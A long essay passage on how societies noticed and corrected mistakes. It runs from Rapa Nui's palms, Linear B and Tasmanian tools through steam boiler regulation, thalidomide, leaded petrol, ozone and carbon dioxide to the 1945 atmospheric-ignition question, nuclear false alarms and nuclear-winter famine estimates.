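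Rapa Nui's forest disappeared, but researchers disagree about why. Hunt and Lipo (2025) argue in *Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui* that rats, which arrived in the settlers' canoes, did much of the damage by eating the palm nuts. In their model the rats could reach 11.2 million within 47 years, and if they ate 95% of the nuts, no new palms would grow. Critics such as Mieth and Bork think the rats mattered little compared with people. Lipo explains in Binghamton University's *Rats played major role in Easter Island's deforestation, study reveals* that farmers elsewhere in the Pacific burned a patch of forest to enrich the soil, moved on and let the trees grow back. This failed on Rapa Nui because the palms took about 70 years to bear fruit and the rats ate the nuts before they could sprout.

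Lipo says that losing the palms was sad but not a disaster for the islanders, who needed cleared land for food and turned to rock gardens. This is a plausible account of how they fed themselves, but the palm species is extinct, so the forest could never recover. The worst human losses came later and from outside. In the 1860s Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the population, smallpox followed, and only about 110 islanders were left.

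### How people can lose a skill

The first settlers of Rapa Nui had crossed thousands of kilometres of open sea, but their descendants gave up long voyages. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of wood for canoes, while Lipo doubts that the island's palms could have supplied suitable timber. Whatever the reason, knowledge that nobody uses is hard to keep, and a society may need it to correct its next mistake.

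Writing in Greece is the clearest case of such a loss. From about 1400 BC, palace officials in Mycenaean Greece kept accounts in Linear B, a script with nearly ninety signs for syllables and others for goods such as wool and oil. When the palaces fell, around 1200 BC, the script went out of use on the mainland and Crete. Greeks there did not write again until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet, around the eighth century BC. Nobody could read Linear B until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952.

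As far as anyone knows, the Bronze Age collapse was not a technological mistake, but the loss of Linear B shows how the survival of knowledge can depend on the way it is stored. Scholars who compare handwriting on the tablets have identified about a hundred scribes at most at Knossos, the largest archive, and fewer elsewhere. They wrote for the palaces and apparently for hardly anyone else. Having scribes at several palaces gave the script what looked like plenty of backup copies, like Eubanks's hard drives, but all the scribes depended on the same kind of employer. Once the palaces were gone, there was no reason to train new ones. People on Cyprus, by contrast, kept using a related script for centuries. The mainland Greeks eventually got a better writing system, but only because they had neighbours who could write.

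Tasmania had no such neighbours, because rising seas had cut it off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Earlier archaeological sites contain bone tools and plentiful fish bones, but both disappear by about 3,500 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a much smaller set of tools than the Aboriginal peoples across the strait.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed an explanation in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Suppose that everyone in a group of N people tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies are worse than the original, by an amount α on average, but they vary, with a spread of β, and in a large group somebody will probably do better than the teacher. The average skill then changes in each generation by

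−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

so it rises only if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). For a fairly simple skill with α/β = 7, about 620 people are enough. For a harder one with α/β = 9, it takes about 4,550. These ratios are only illustrations, but an island of 4,000 people, roughly Henrich's figure for Tasmania, would keep the first skill and slowly lose the second, even though nobody made any particular mistake.

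Dwight Read, also an anthropologist, replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools suited their environment and way of life. On this view, they may have stopped fishing because other sources gave them more food for the same effort. Vaesen, Collard, Cosgrove and Roebroeks criticized the model itself in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), arguing that hunter-gatherers often learn from parents and other relatives rather than from the most skilled person on the island, and that the evidence doesn't show that larger populations consistently have more complex tools.

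Researchers disagree about whether the Tasmanians lost the ability to make these things or stopped wanting them, and the absence of bone tools is consistent with both explanations. Henrich's model still shows how isolation could erode a skill, but Tasmania is a doubtful example. Either way, the Tasmanians had lived on the island for tens of thousands of years before the British arrived. The violence and disease of British colonisation after 1803 nearly destroyed them, but their descendants live there today.

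### Animals that hunters could not bring back

Pre-industrial societies had no way to bring back an extinct species, although people can reinvent a lost script. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, many of the world's largest land animals died out, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and Australia's giant marsupials. Researchers still dispute how far human hunters were responsible.

The evidence that hunting caused the extinctions is partly about timing. Many of the animals had survived earlier swings in climate but disappeared after people arrived. In North America, though, people spread while the ice age was ending, so the effects of hunting and climate are hard to separate. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022), in their *Reply to* Pelton and colleagues, defend an earlier study in which they found no relationship between the numbers of humans and of large animals there, although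 most theories of overhunting predict one. Pelton and colleagues had objected that no accurate measure of either population exists for the crucial period between about 15,000 and 11,700 years ago. If that is right, the same data can't be used to rule out overhunting either. Many researchers now think that people contributed to the extinctions on at least some continents, and that the importance of climate varied from place to place.

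The evidence is much better for islands that people reached late. When Polynesians settled New Zealand in about 1300, it had nine species of moa, a group of flightless birds. The largest weighed over 200 kilograms. All nine species were extinct within about two centuries, and no change in climate was large enough to explain it. Haast's eagle, which preyed on moa, died out too.

Hunters could easily miss a slower decline. Suppose a herd can grow by 3% a year and hunters kill 4%, so it shrinks by about 1% a year. Over 30 years of hunting, one person would see it fall by about a quarter, and might blame a run of bad seasons. After 460 years, only 1% of the herd would remain. Each generation would take the herd it grew up with as normal, so the total loss could go unnoticed until very few animals were left. A band that held back would also gain little, since its neighbours could kill the animals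 it had spared.

The people usually carried on. Māori turned to fish, seabirds and crops, and remembered the loss in a traditional saying that describes something as lost as the moa is lost. They had noticed the harm and adapted to it, but nobody could repair the damage.

### Isolation

Distance did a lot to contain these mistakes. Salt in Larsa's fields did not harm Babylon's, and the loss of Rapa Nui's palms did not destroy forests on other islands. Even when a society or ecosystem did not survive, its neighbours usually did, and humanity as a whole carried on. Riris and colleagues cite the Norse settlers of Greenland, whose turn to a narrow diet of seafood protected them from failed harvests in the short run but left them more vulnerable as the North Atlantic cooled. Their settlements had ended by about 1500, while the Inuit further along the coast remained.

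The same distance also slowed the spread of lessons between societies. Polynesian settlers took rats to one island after another, and native birds disappeared on many of them, because what people learned on one island reached the next too late or not at all. Contact could have spread such warnings, as it spread the alphabet to the Greeks. But it could also bring slave raiders and smallpox, so outsiders were sometimes a greater danger to a small, isolated people than any mistake of their own.

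## How did industrial societies learn from their mistakes, and what could they not undo?

In the industrial era, news of a failure travelled much further than it had between Pacific islands. By the mid-nineteenth century an engineer in Manchester could read about boiler experiments in Philadelphia, and people were founding organisations to collect and enforce such lessons. For steam boilers, learning and enforcing the lessons took about a century, and thousands of people died in the meantime.

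### Steam boilers

The water in a working boiler is under pressure, so it can be much hotter than water in an open pan. If the shell tears, the pressure drops and some of the water turns to steam at once, so a single tear could bring down a building. In 1872 the engineer Edward Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, described early boilers made of copper or cast iron, some with tops of lead or even wood. One in London exploded in 1815 because its cast-iron shell was too thin on one side. Two years later a parliamentary committee recommended wrought-iron boilers, inspection and testing of every boiler, and two safety valves on each, set to open at a third of the test pressure. But Britain did not require official inquiries into boiler explosions in general until 1882, or regular inspection of factory boilers until 1901.

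The United States acted sooner, though only on steamboats. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that explosions on American steamboats killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. After the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis in 1830, killing about 60, the government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers exploded. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research.

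The Franklin team experimented from 1831 to 1836, even bursting boilers in a quarry, and found that water in an overheated boiler did not split into hydrogen and oxygen and then detonate, contrary to what many people believed. They also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it until 1849, when the Patent Office issued 10,000 copies of long extracts. In 1866 an English jury still blamed an explosion on decomposed steam, according to Marten, when the likely cause was a manhole that had weakened the shell.

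Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law required inspections twice a year but did not say what inspectors should check. Boat owners paid the inspector $5 a visit, which was his only income from the job, so he had little reason to fail a boiler. Langlois and colleagues found no sign that this law reduced explosions.

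A second law, in 1852, created a federal inspection service whose officers could order changes at any time. Every year they had to test each boiler by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working level. Water is safer than steam because it barely expands if the boiler bursts. The law also required a safety valve in a locked case, because crews sometimes weighted the valves down to get more power.

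The figures in Langlois and colleagues imply that 16 explosions on the western rivers killed 238 people in 1852, while 5 explosions killed 10 people in 1853, even though traffic had grown. Their statistical model estimates that the law reduced the explosion rate to about 35% of what it would otherwise have been (an effect of −1.049 on the logarithm of the rate, where e^(−1.049) ≈ 0.35).

But steamboats had been getting safer for years before the second law. The rate fell from about 24 explosions per billion person-miles in 1836–38 to about 7 in 1849–51. One reason was the independent "doctor pump", which owners widely adopted shortly before 1852. The old pumps ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped feeding water to the boilers whenever a boat docked, while the fires kept burning. The water level fell and the exposed metal overheated and weakened, so most explosions happened at or near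 a dock. The new pump may account for some of the improvement that the model attributes to the law. By 1860 the gap between the model's forecast without the law (3.7 explosions per billion person-miles) and the actual rate (2.2) was much smaller than in 1853.

Regulators also made mistakes. The Treasury introduced a patented safety guard that proved controversial and failed (Bernhardt, 2008, *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*). The law also failed to protect the passengers of the steamboat *Sultana*, which was carrying more than 2,200 people, against a legal limit of 376, when three of its four boilers exploded in April 1865. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* puts the death toll at more than 1,500, and Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler* puts it at more than 1,800.

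On land, private groups started inspecting boilers before governments did. In 1853, an explosion at a Blackburn mill killed seven people. The engineer William Fairbairn traced it to a defective boiler and then proposed an inspection service for factory owners. Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association* dates the service to 1854 and calls it the first boiler inspection authority in Britain. The service could inspect only its members' boilers, and boiler explosions across the country killed 617 people between 1864 and 1874.

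Collecting records of boiler explosions was almost as important as inspecting boilers. By 1866 Marten had listed 1,046 explosions, which had killed 4,076 people. He could not assign a cause to 397 of the explosions. Among the rest, the most common causes were worn or corroded metal (145) and excessive pressure (137), sometimes because someone had deliberately wedged a safety valve shut. He complained that newspapers described the wreckage at length but left out the boiler's size, construction and working pressure, which an engineer needed to find the cause.

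In the same year, a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. According to the company, now called HSB, factory owners had assumed that their boilers would explode and that they would lose a worker or two. The company sold insurance together with inspection, so it lost money when its inspectors missed a fault. Inspectors under the 1838 law had lacked this motive to find faults.

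Explosions remained common, however. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (March 1881) printed the company's records, which show that 170 American boilers exploded in 1880, killing 259 people. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) counts more than 2,000 explosions over the following decade. There were more boilers, and owners used part of the improvement in boilers to get more power rather than more safety, raising the typical pressure from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890.

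On 20 March 1905 an old backup boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and shot up through three floors and the roof. The explosion killed 58 people and injured 117. Inspectors had examined the inside of the boiler about a year earlier and the outside a month before, according to the New England Historical Society, so inspection alone was not enough. Massachusetts set up a board to write boiler rules and published them in 1908. ASME formed a committee in 1911 to write a general code and published it in 1915, according to its *Engineering History*. Some manufacturers and railway managers objected, and one Philadelphia engineer accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company.

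ASME's first boiler code had 114 small pages, and by 2001 the code had more than 16,000. ASME reports that 49 US states and every Canadian province have put parts of it into law. Boilers still wear out and operators still make mistakes, but Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) describes catastrophic pressure vessel explosions as now extremely rare.

By then each step of the correction loop was somebody's job. Investigators and record-keepers noticed the faults, inspectors could stop a dangerous boiler, insurers paid for damage, and committees changed the rules. The delay was only partly due to ignorance. The committee of 1817 had already recommended stronger metal, testing and safety valves, but for most of the century nobody had both the authority and the motive to make every owner follow that advice.

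### Wildavsky's defence of trial and error

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) argued in a letter, *Trial Without Error*, that people make a technology safe by using it, finding its faults and correcting them. He remarked that the steam engine would have been rejected if people had demanded proof of its safety in advance. First models are rarely reliable, and fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from. Banning a technology therefore forgoes its benefits and also prevents a safer second model from being developed.

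His other argument is that people can imagine far more harms than have happened, so a society that tries to guard against all of them has fewer resources left for the one it failed to imagine. The expense also drives out small producers, leaving a few large organisations that all respond in the same way and so make the same mistakes.

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky distinguishes anticipation, which means preventing harm before it occurs, from resilience, which means "learning from error how to bounce back in better shape". He thinks resilience is usually better, but he accepts anticipation where people can reliably predict a danger and know how to prevent it. In his letter he also proposes guarding against the most likely or most dangerous harms and dealing with the rest as they occur. He would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy supply, because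 he wanted a variety of sources in case one failed.

*The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had considered the case where institutions are so distrusted, or conditions seem so precarious, that the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe. People then need to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover", but a society that does so may exhaust itself preparing for disasters that would never have come. Wildavsky was therefore not defending trial and error for every danger, which matters when people apply his argument to AI.

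The history of boilers supports him fairly well. Each explosion was a local disaster, its cause left traces in the torn metal, and people elsewhere could use the lesson. But people learned more from the explosions because somebody investigated them, and those who died were often passengers or workers who had no say in how the boiler was run. The Franklin Institute's quarry experiments also suggest a way to get the evidence of a real trial without most of the harm, since its researchers made errors on purpose where nobody was travelling on the boiler.

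### Thalidomide, leaded petrol and the ozone layer

This section includes the next three mistakes because they involve mass-produced chemicals, an industrial technology, although much of their history falls after 1945. In the table, "time to notice" is the time from the first sale to strong public evidence of harm.

| Mistake | Time to notice | Time to stop | Damage left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | About 4 years (1957 to 1961) | Days to months in most countries | More than 10,000 children born with severe defects, many of whom died early |
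| Leaded petrol | About 45 years for harm to the public, though refinery workers died in 1924 | About 50 more years, to 2021 | Lasting effects on children's brains, lead in soil |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | About 44 years to the first warning (1974), 55 to the discovery of the ozone hole | 13 years from the warning to a treaty, then more than 20 to phase out the main chemicals worldwide | An ozone layer that needs most of this century to recover |

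The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many doctors prescribed it for morning sickness. In 1961, doctors Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia separately linked it to children born with missing or shortened limbs. This defect was so rare that a few dozen cases were enough to make doctors suspicious. If thalidomide had caused a small increase in a common illness, they might have taken decades to notice. Grünenthal withdrew the drug within about two weeks of Lenz's warning, but Canada kept it on sale for about three more months. Stopping was easy once people knew, because other sedatives were available and nobody had built an industry around this one.

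Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide because the evidence of safety was inadequate. Trial samples still reached American patients, but the country had only about 17 known cases of birth defects from the drug. Her refusal is a good argument for asking for evidence first, at least when the evidence is easy to collect and delay does little harm. This approach still involves some trial and error, since companies learn about a new drug by giving it to a few people and watching for problems. After the scandal, the United States and many other countries made their drug-testing rules much stricter.

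Leaded petrol went on sale in Ohio in 1923. Engineers at General Motors had found that a lead compound prevented "knocking", which happens when fuel in an engine ignites at the wrong moment. In 1924 workers who made or handled the compound died of lead poisoning, and in 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. Sales stopped for about a year while an official committee investigated. The committee found no good grounds for a ban but recommended further study. Over the next four decades, scientists paid by the industry did most of the research.

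Collingridge's dilemma of control, from his book *The Social Control of Technology*, helps explain what happened next, because people had proof of the harm only once leaded petrol had become expensive to replace. In 1925 a ban would have affected a new product with a small market. By 1970 carmakers had designed engines around leaded fuel, refineries were equipped to make it, and millions of drivers owned cars that used it. Phasing it out meant changing engines, refineries and cars together, while many garages sold both leaded and unleaded petrol.

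The dilemma fits the early years less well, because people had already warned of the harm. In 1925 they could not prove it, and officials let sales resume. Proof was hard to get because lead slightly lowered the average intelligence of many children, an effect much less conspicuous than the new illness that thalidomide caused. No parent could tell how intelligent their own child would otherwise have been. Even in the 1970s, American cars switched to unleaded petrol partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers had begun fitting to control other pollutants.

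Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, 98 years after the first sale. Many small aircraft still use leaded fuel. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood has fallen by more than 90% since the late 1970s, which has greatly benefited later generations. But adults who lost mental ability because lead damaged their brains in childhood did not get it back.

Thomas Midgley, who led the work on leaded petrol, also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies began selling around 1930 for refrigerators and later used in spray cans and foams. CFCs replaced toxic and flammable gases, and they seemed safe because they hardly react with anything. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that this very stability would let them drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine.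 A chlorine atom can then destroy ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so it can repeat the process thousands of times. Losing ozone matters because ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, based on the theory. But the theory predicted a gradual loss of ozone, and nobody expected the deep hole over Antarctica that British scientists reported in 1985. Reactions on the icy clouds there were destroying ozone much faster than predicted. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs. As the evidence and the substitutes improved, governments tightened it to require a complete phase-out by 1996 in industrial countries and by 2010 in developing countries.

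Negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had several advantages. Instruments could measure ozone loss directly every year. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments could control the supply without changing the habits of everyone who owned a refrigerator. DuPont, the largest producer, could also expect to sell the substitutes. Some of those substitutes turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the protocol to reduce them too. Scientists expect this amendment to avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100 (Braun, 2023, *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius*).

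CFCs can stay in the air for decades, so ending production did not quickly repair the damage. According to the official 2022 assessment, cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if policies stay as they are. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) puts Antarctic recovery in the 2070s. The next official assessment, due at the end of 2026 according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), may revise these dates.

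The large hole in 2026 does not mean that the treaty has stopped working. The 2025 hole was among the smallest since 1992, and the 2026 hole grew to about 27 million square kilometres mainly because the ring of winds around the Antarctic was unusually strong. Paul Newman, a NASA ozone researcher quoted by ABC Audio, estimates that the 2026 hole could have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if the air had held as much ozone-depleting gas as it did in 2000.

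### Carbon dioxide

People have known for decades that carbon dioxide emissions warm the climate but have not stopped them. Huzar worried about emissions from factories in the 1850s. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated their warming effect in 1896, and scientists have measured the gas continuously since 1958. In 1992 governments agreed in a United Nations treaty to prevent dangerous interference with the climate.

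The concentration of carbon dioxide still reached 426.8 parts per million in 2025, 153% of its pre-industrial level, according to the World Meteorological Organization's latest bulletin, reported in CBS News' *Greenhouse gas levels set records in 2025, U.N. says, expressing alarm* (2026). It rose by 2.8 parts per million in a year, compared with about 0.8 a year in the 1960s. ZDFheute's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026) reports a forecast from the Global Carbon Project, an international research group, that emissions will reach 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. Emissions from coal, oil and gas fell by 0.4%, probably in part because the Iran war reduced oil use, but emissions from fires and other changes in land use rose by more.

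A small cut in emissions would slow the rise in carbon dioxide but not stop it. About 7.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide raises the concentration by one part per million, so the 42.8 billion tonnes emitted in 2025 would have added about 5.5 parts per million if all of it had stayed in the air. Land and oceans absorb about half, which leaves roughly the rise that scientists measured. If people had emitted 10% less, the concentration would still have risen by more than 2 parts per million. A river may soon become cleaner after a factory stops discharging waste into it, but the carbon dioxide already in the air would keep the planet warm for centuries even if all emissions ended.

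The conditions that helped with ozone are much weaker here. Scientists can measure the gas and the warming, but almost everybody uses fossil fuels, directly or through what they buy, so there is no small group of producers whose product the world could easily do without. Solar panels, wind turbines and electric cars are good substitutes for many uses. Replacing the fuel in steelmaking, shipping and long flights is harder, and power stations and blast furnaces last for decades. This is Collingridge's late stage on a much larger scale than leaded petrol. (Burning the easiest coal and oil also leaves less for anyone who might one day have to rebuild an industrial society.)

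People can remove carbon dioxide from the air, for instance by planting trees or using machines that capture it. But even after they stopped emitting it, they would have to remove at least 78 billion tonnes, nearly two years of current emissions, to lower the concentration by only 10 parts per million. The oceans would also release some of the carbon dioxide they have absorbed. Newer removal methods still play a tiny role, according to ZDFheute.

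It also reports that the world can emit only about 150 billion tonnes more and still limit long-term warming to 1.5 °C, which is less than four years of emissions at the current rate. To return to 1.5 °C or below by the end of the century, the world would have to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 45% from their 2025 level by 2035. Countries' planned measures would cut them by at most 15%.

Wildavsky's conditions for anticipation seem to hold for global warming, since scientists predicted it and people know that burning less fossil fuel would limit it. In *But Is It True?*, published in 1995 after his death, Wildavsky himself doubted much of the evidence. Applying his rule therefore requires someone to judge when a prediction is good enough, and he set a higher standard than most climate scientists did.

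Some correction is still possible after the world misses the 1.5 °C limit, because every tonne of emissions that people avoid reduces the eventual warming. But some losses become irreversible sooner than others. A coral reef or a low-lying island may be beyond saving while most cities can still adapt, and a species that dies out because of warming is lost permanently, as the moa was.

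## What did nuclear weapons and global networks change?

Global warming is slow enough that people have been able to measure it and argue about it for decades. In 1942, physicists meeting in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build an atomic bomb considered a danger that would have left no time for either. One of them, Edward Teller, worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere.

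### A question to answer before the trial

Teller was thinking of nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. If nitrogen is hot enough, its nuclei fuse and release energy. A bomb might start this reaction, and the energy might then heat the surrounding air until it reacted too, and so on around the planet. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to become head of the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled from Berkeley to Michigan to discuss the problem with the physicist Arthur Compton. They concluded that they needed experiments to rule out the reaction spreading in this way.

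Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the bomb would not produce a high enough temperature or pressure. In a 1982 interview that Nautilus quotes, he said he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute", and that Teller's calculation contained unjustified assumptions. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists were relying on theory at the Trinity test in July 1945.

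Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument a year later in a secret report, LA-602. They compared how fast a region of very hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the products fly apart and share their energy with other nuclei and with electrons. Electrons moving that fast give off X-rays, and air is so transparent to X-rays that most of this energy would escape instead of heating the next layer. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss, so the report's test was a ratio:

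safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

The three physicists made assumptions that favoured ignition. For example, in one version of the calculation they supposed that two nuclei would react every time they touched. The losses were still larger at every temperature. The safety factor was lowest, at about 1.6, at a little over 10 million electronvolts, or about 120 billion degrees.

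A ratio of 1.6 is a thin margin when life on Earth is at stake, but the bomb could not come close to that temperature. By the report's estimate, the reaction could sustain itself only if a ball of air about 57 metres in radius became that hot, because the products would carry too much energy out of a smaller ball. Heating that much air would require fissioning about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, while the Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram.

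Later work showed that the safety margin was wider than first calculated. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure these reactions, without telling the experimenters what the data were for. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen nuclei fused less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that the oceans could ignite only if they held twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do and someone detonated a bomb of 20 million megatons.

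All this evidence came after the decision to test. Compton later called ignition "the ultimate catastrophe" and, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk it. But Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test in July 1945. In an interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

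*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. A physicist can show that losses exceed gains, but that is an argument that ignition is impossible, and the remaining risk is mostly the chance that the argument contains a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about improbable disasters generally in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The chance of disaster is

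P(argument sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose that there is no risk if the argument is sound, that one such argument in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and that ignition would follow in 1% of those cases. The risk of ignition is then one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's limit. These inputs are invented, but physicists did make errors of this kind. In 1954 American designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died.

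The designers could correct the lithium error because the world survived the explosion. If the physicists had been wrong about the atmosphere igniting, nobody would have been left to correct the mistake, so they had to settle that question before the test. Their confidence was probably justified, but they could have safely measured nitrogen reactions in a laboratory first, much as the Franklin Institute burst its boilers in a quarry. They should have done so before taking a risk that could not be undone, but they made the measurements afterwards.

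### Two false alarms

Nuclear war proved a more serious danger than ignition. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to travel between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take less than fifteen minutes. Since an attack could destroy missiles on the ground, leaders may think they must launch their own before the enemy's missiles arrive. Nobody can recall a missile after launch, so if the warning is false, the correction window closes when the first missile leaves. Officers have only minutes to notice the error and tell the people who might give the order.

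On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado, the Pentagon and other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the president could command a nuclear war took off without him. Officers meanwhile checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and resolved the alarm in about six minutes. The attack was a simulation that had somehow got into the computer that supplied live warnings.

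The Air Force responded by building a separate site for tests. But in June 1980 a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused more false warnings, and bomber crews started their engines. The first correction had removed only one source of false warnings.

The second false alarm began shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. In a bunker near Moscow, a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Had he been wrong, ground radars would not have shown it until some minutes later. The system had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

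Nobody knows whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though people often credit him with it. He had no authority to launch anything. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might still have waited for the radars, though at a tense time and with less of the half hour left. In both cases somebody had independent grounds for doubting the warning, which a second system with the same fault could not have provided. The Americans had a second set of instruments, and Petrov had an idea of what a real attack would look like.

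### What near misses can teach

The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have both had nuclear weapons since 1949 and have never fought a nuclear war, but this doesn't show that the risk was very low. If the chance of war had been 1% every year, they would still have had a 46% chance of getting through these 77 years without one. At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been 93%. The record fits either figure fairly well, and would be very surprising only if the risk had been constant at about 4% a year or more. The difference matters a great deal for the future because, over the next century, 1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of war and 0.1% to about 10%.

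Near misses add some information, because a war that began with a false alarm would need two things to happen:

chance of accidental war = chance of a serious alarm × chance that someone launches because of it

Investigators can count the alarms, trace their causes and fix the equipment, as the Air Force did after 1979. They have much less evidence about how likely an alarm is to lead to a launch, since none has. Twenty alarms without a launch would still be compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a chance of up to about 14% per alarm. That chance also varies, because officers who suspect a computer fault in a calm period may be much readier to believe the same warning during a crisis.

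People can also draw the wrong lesson from near misses. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, people who knew about an earlier near miss tended to take greater risks than people who did not, apparently because they counted it as a success. Secrecy makes learning even harder. Marten could publish a list of more than a thousand boiler explosions for any engineer to read, but the public learned of Petrov's alarm only in the 1990s because the Soviet authorities had kept it secret.

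### Soot and harvests

A nuclear war that began by mistake might kill most of its victims in countries that took no part in it. Burning cities would send up soot, and if enough of it reached the stratosphere, where no rain washes it out, it would block sunlight for years. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated how this would affect food supplies. They used a climate model to calculate how six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, would change temperature, rain and sunlight. They fed these changes into models of fish and of the four main crops (maize, rice, soybeans and wheat), then calculated how many people each country could feed.

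The table gives four of their cases. The three smallest are wars between India and Pakistan, and in the largest the United States and its allies fight Russia.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

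In the largest case, temperatures over farmland fell by as much as 14.8 °C, and after three to four years crops produced about 90% fewer calories. In the smallest case, crops produced 7% fewer calories, which would still be the biggest drop since records began in 1961.

The last column is a calculation about food rather than a forecast of deaths. It assumes that countries stop trading food, eat everything they have stored in the first year, and give people half of the grain that livestock would have eaten. Those who can be fed get just enough to live on, and everyone else gets nothing. The study left out greenhouses, hardier crops and unusual foods such as seaweed, which could save lives, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which could cause more deaths. If the world divided its food equally, wasted none at home and ate all the grain it normally feeds to animals, there would be enough for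 everyone even in the 47-million-tonne case. Much of the famine in that case would therefore come from how governments behaved after the war.

The more basic dispute is about the soot. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, breaks the calculation into parts:

soot = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel burned

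Errors in these four parts multiply. If each part could be half or double its best estimate, the total could be anywhere from a sixteenth of its best estimate to sixteen times it, though it would reach those extremes only if all four errors were in the same direction. Some of the soot would also not reach the stratosphere.

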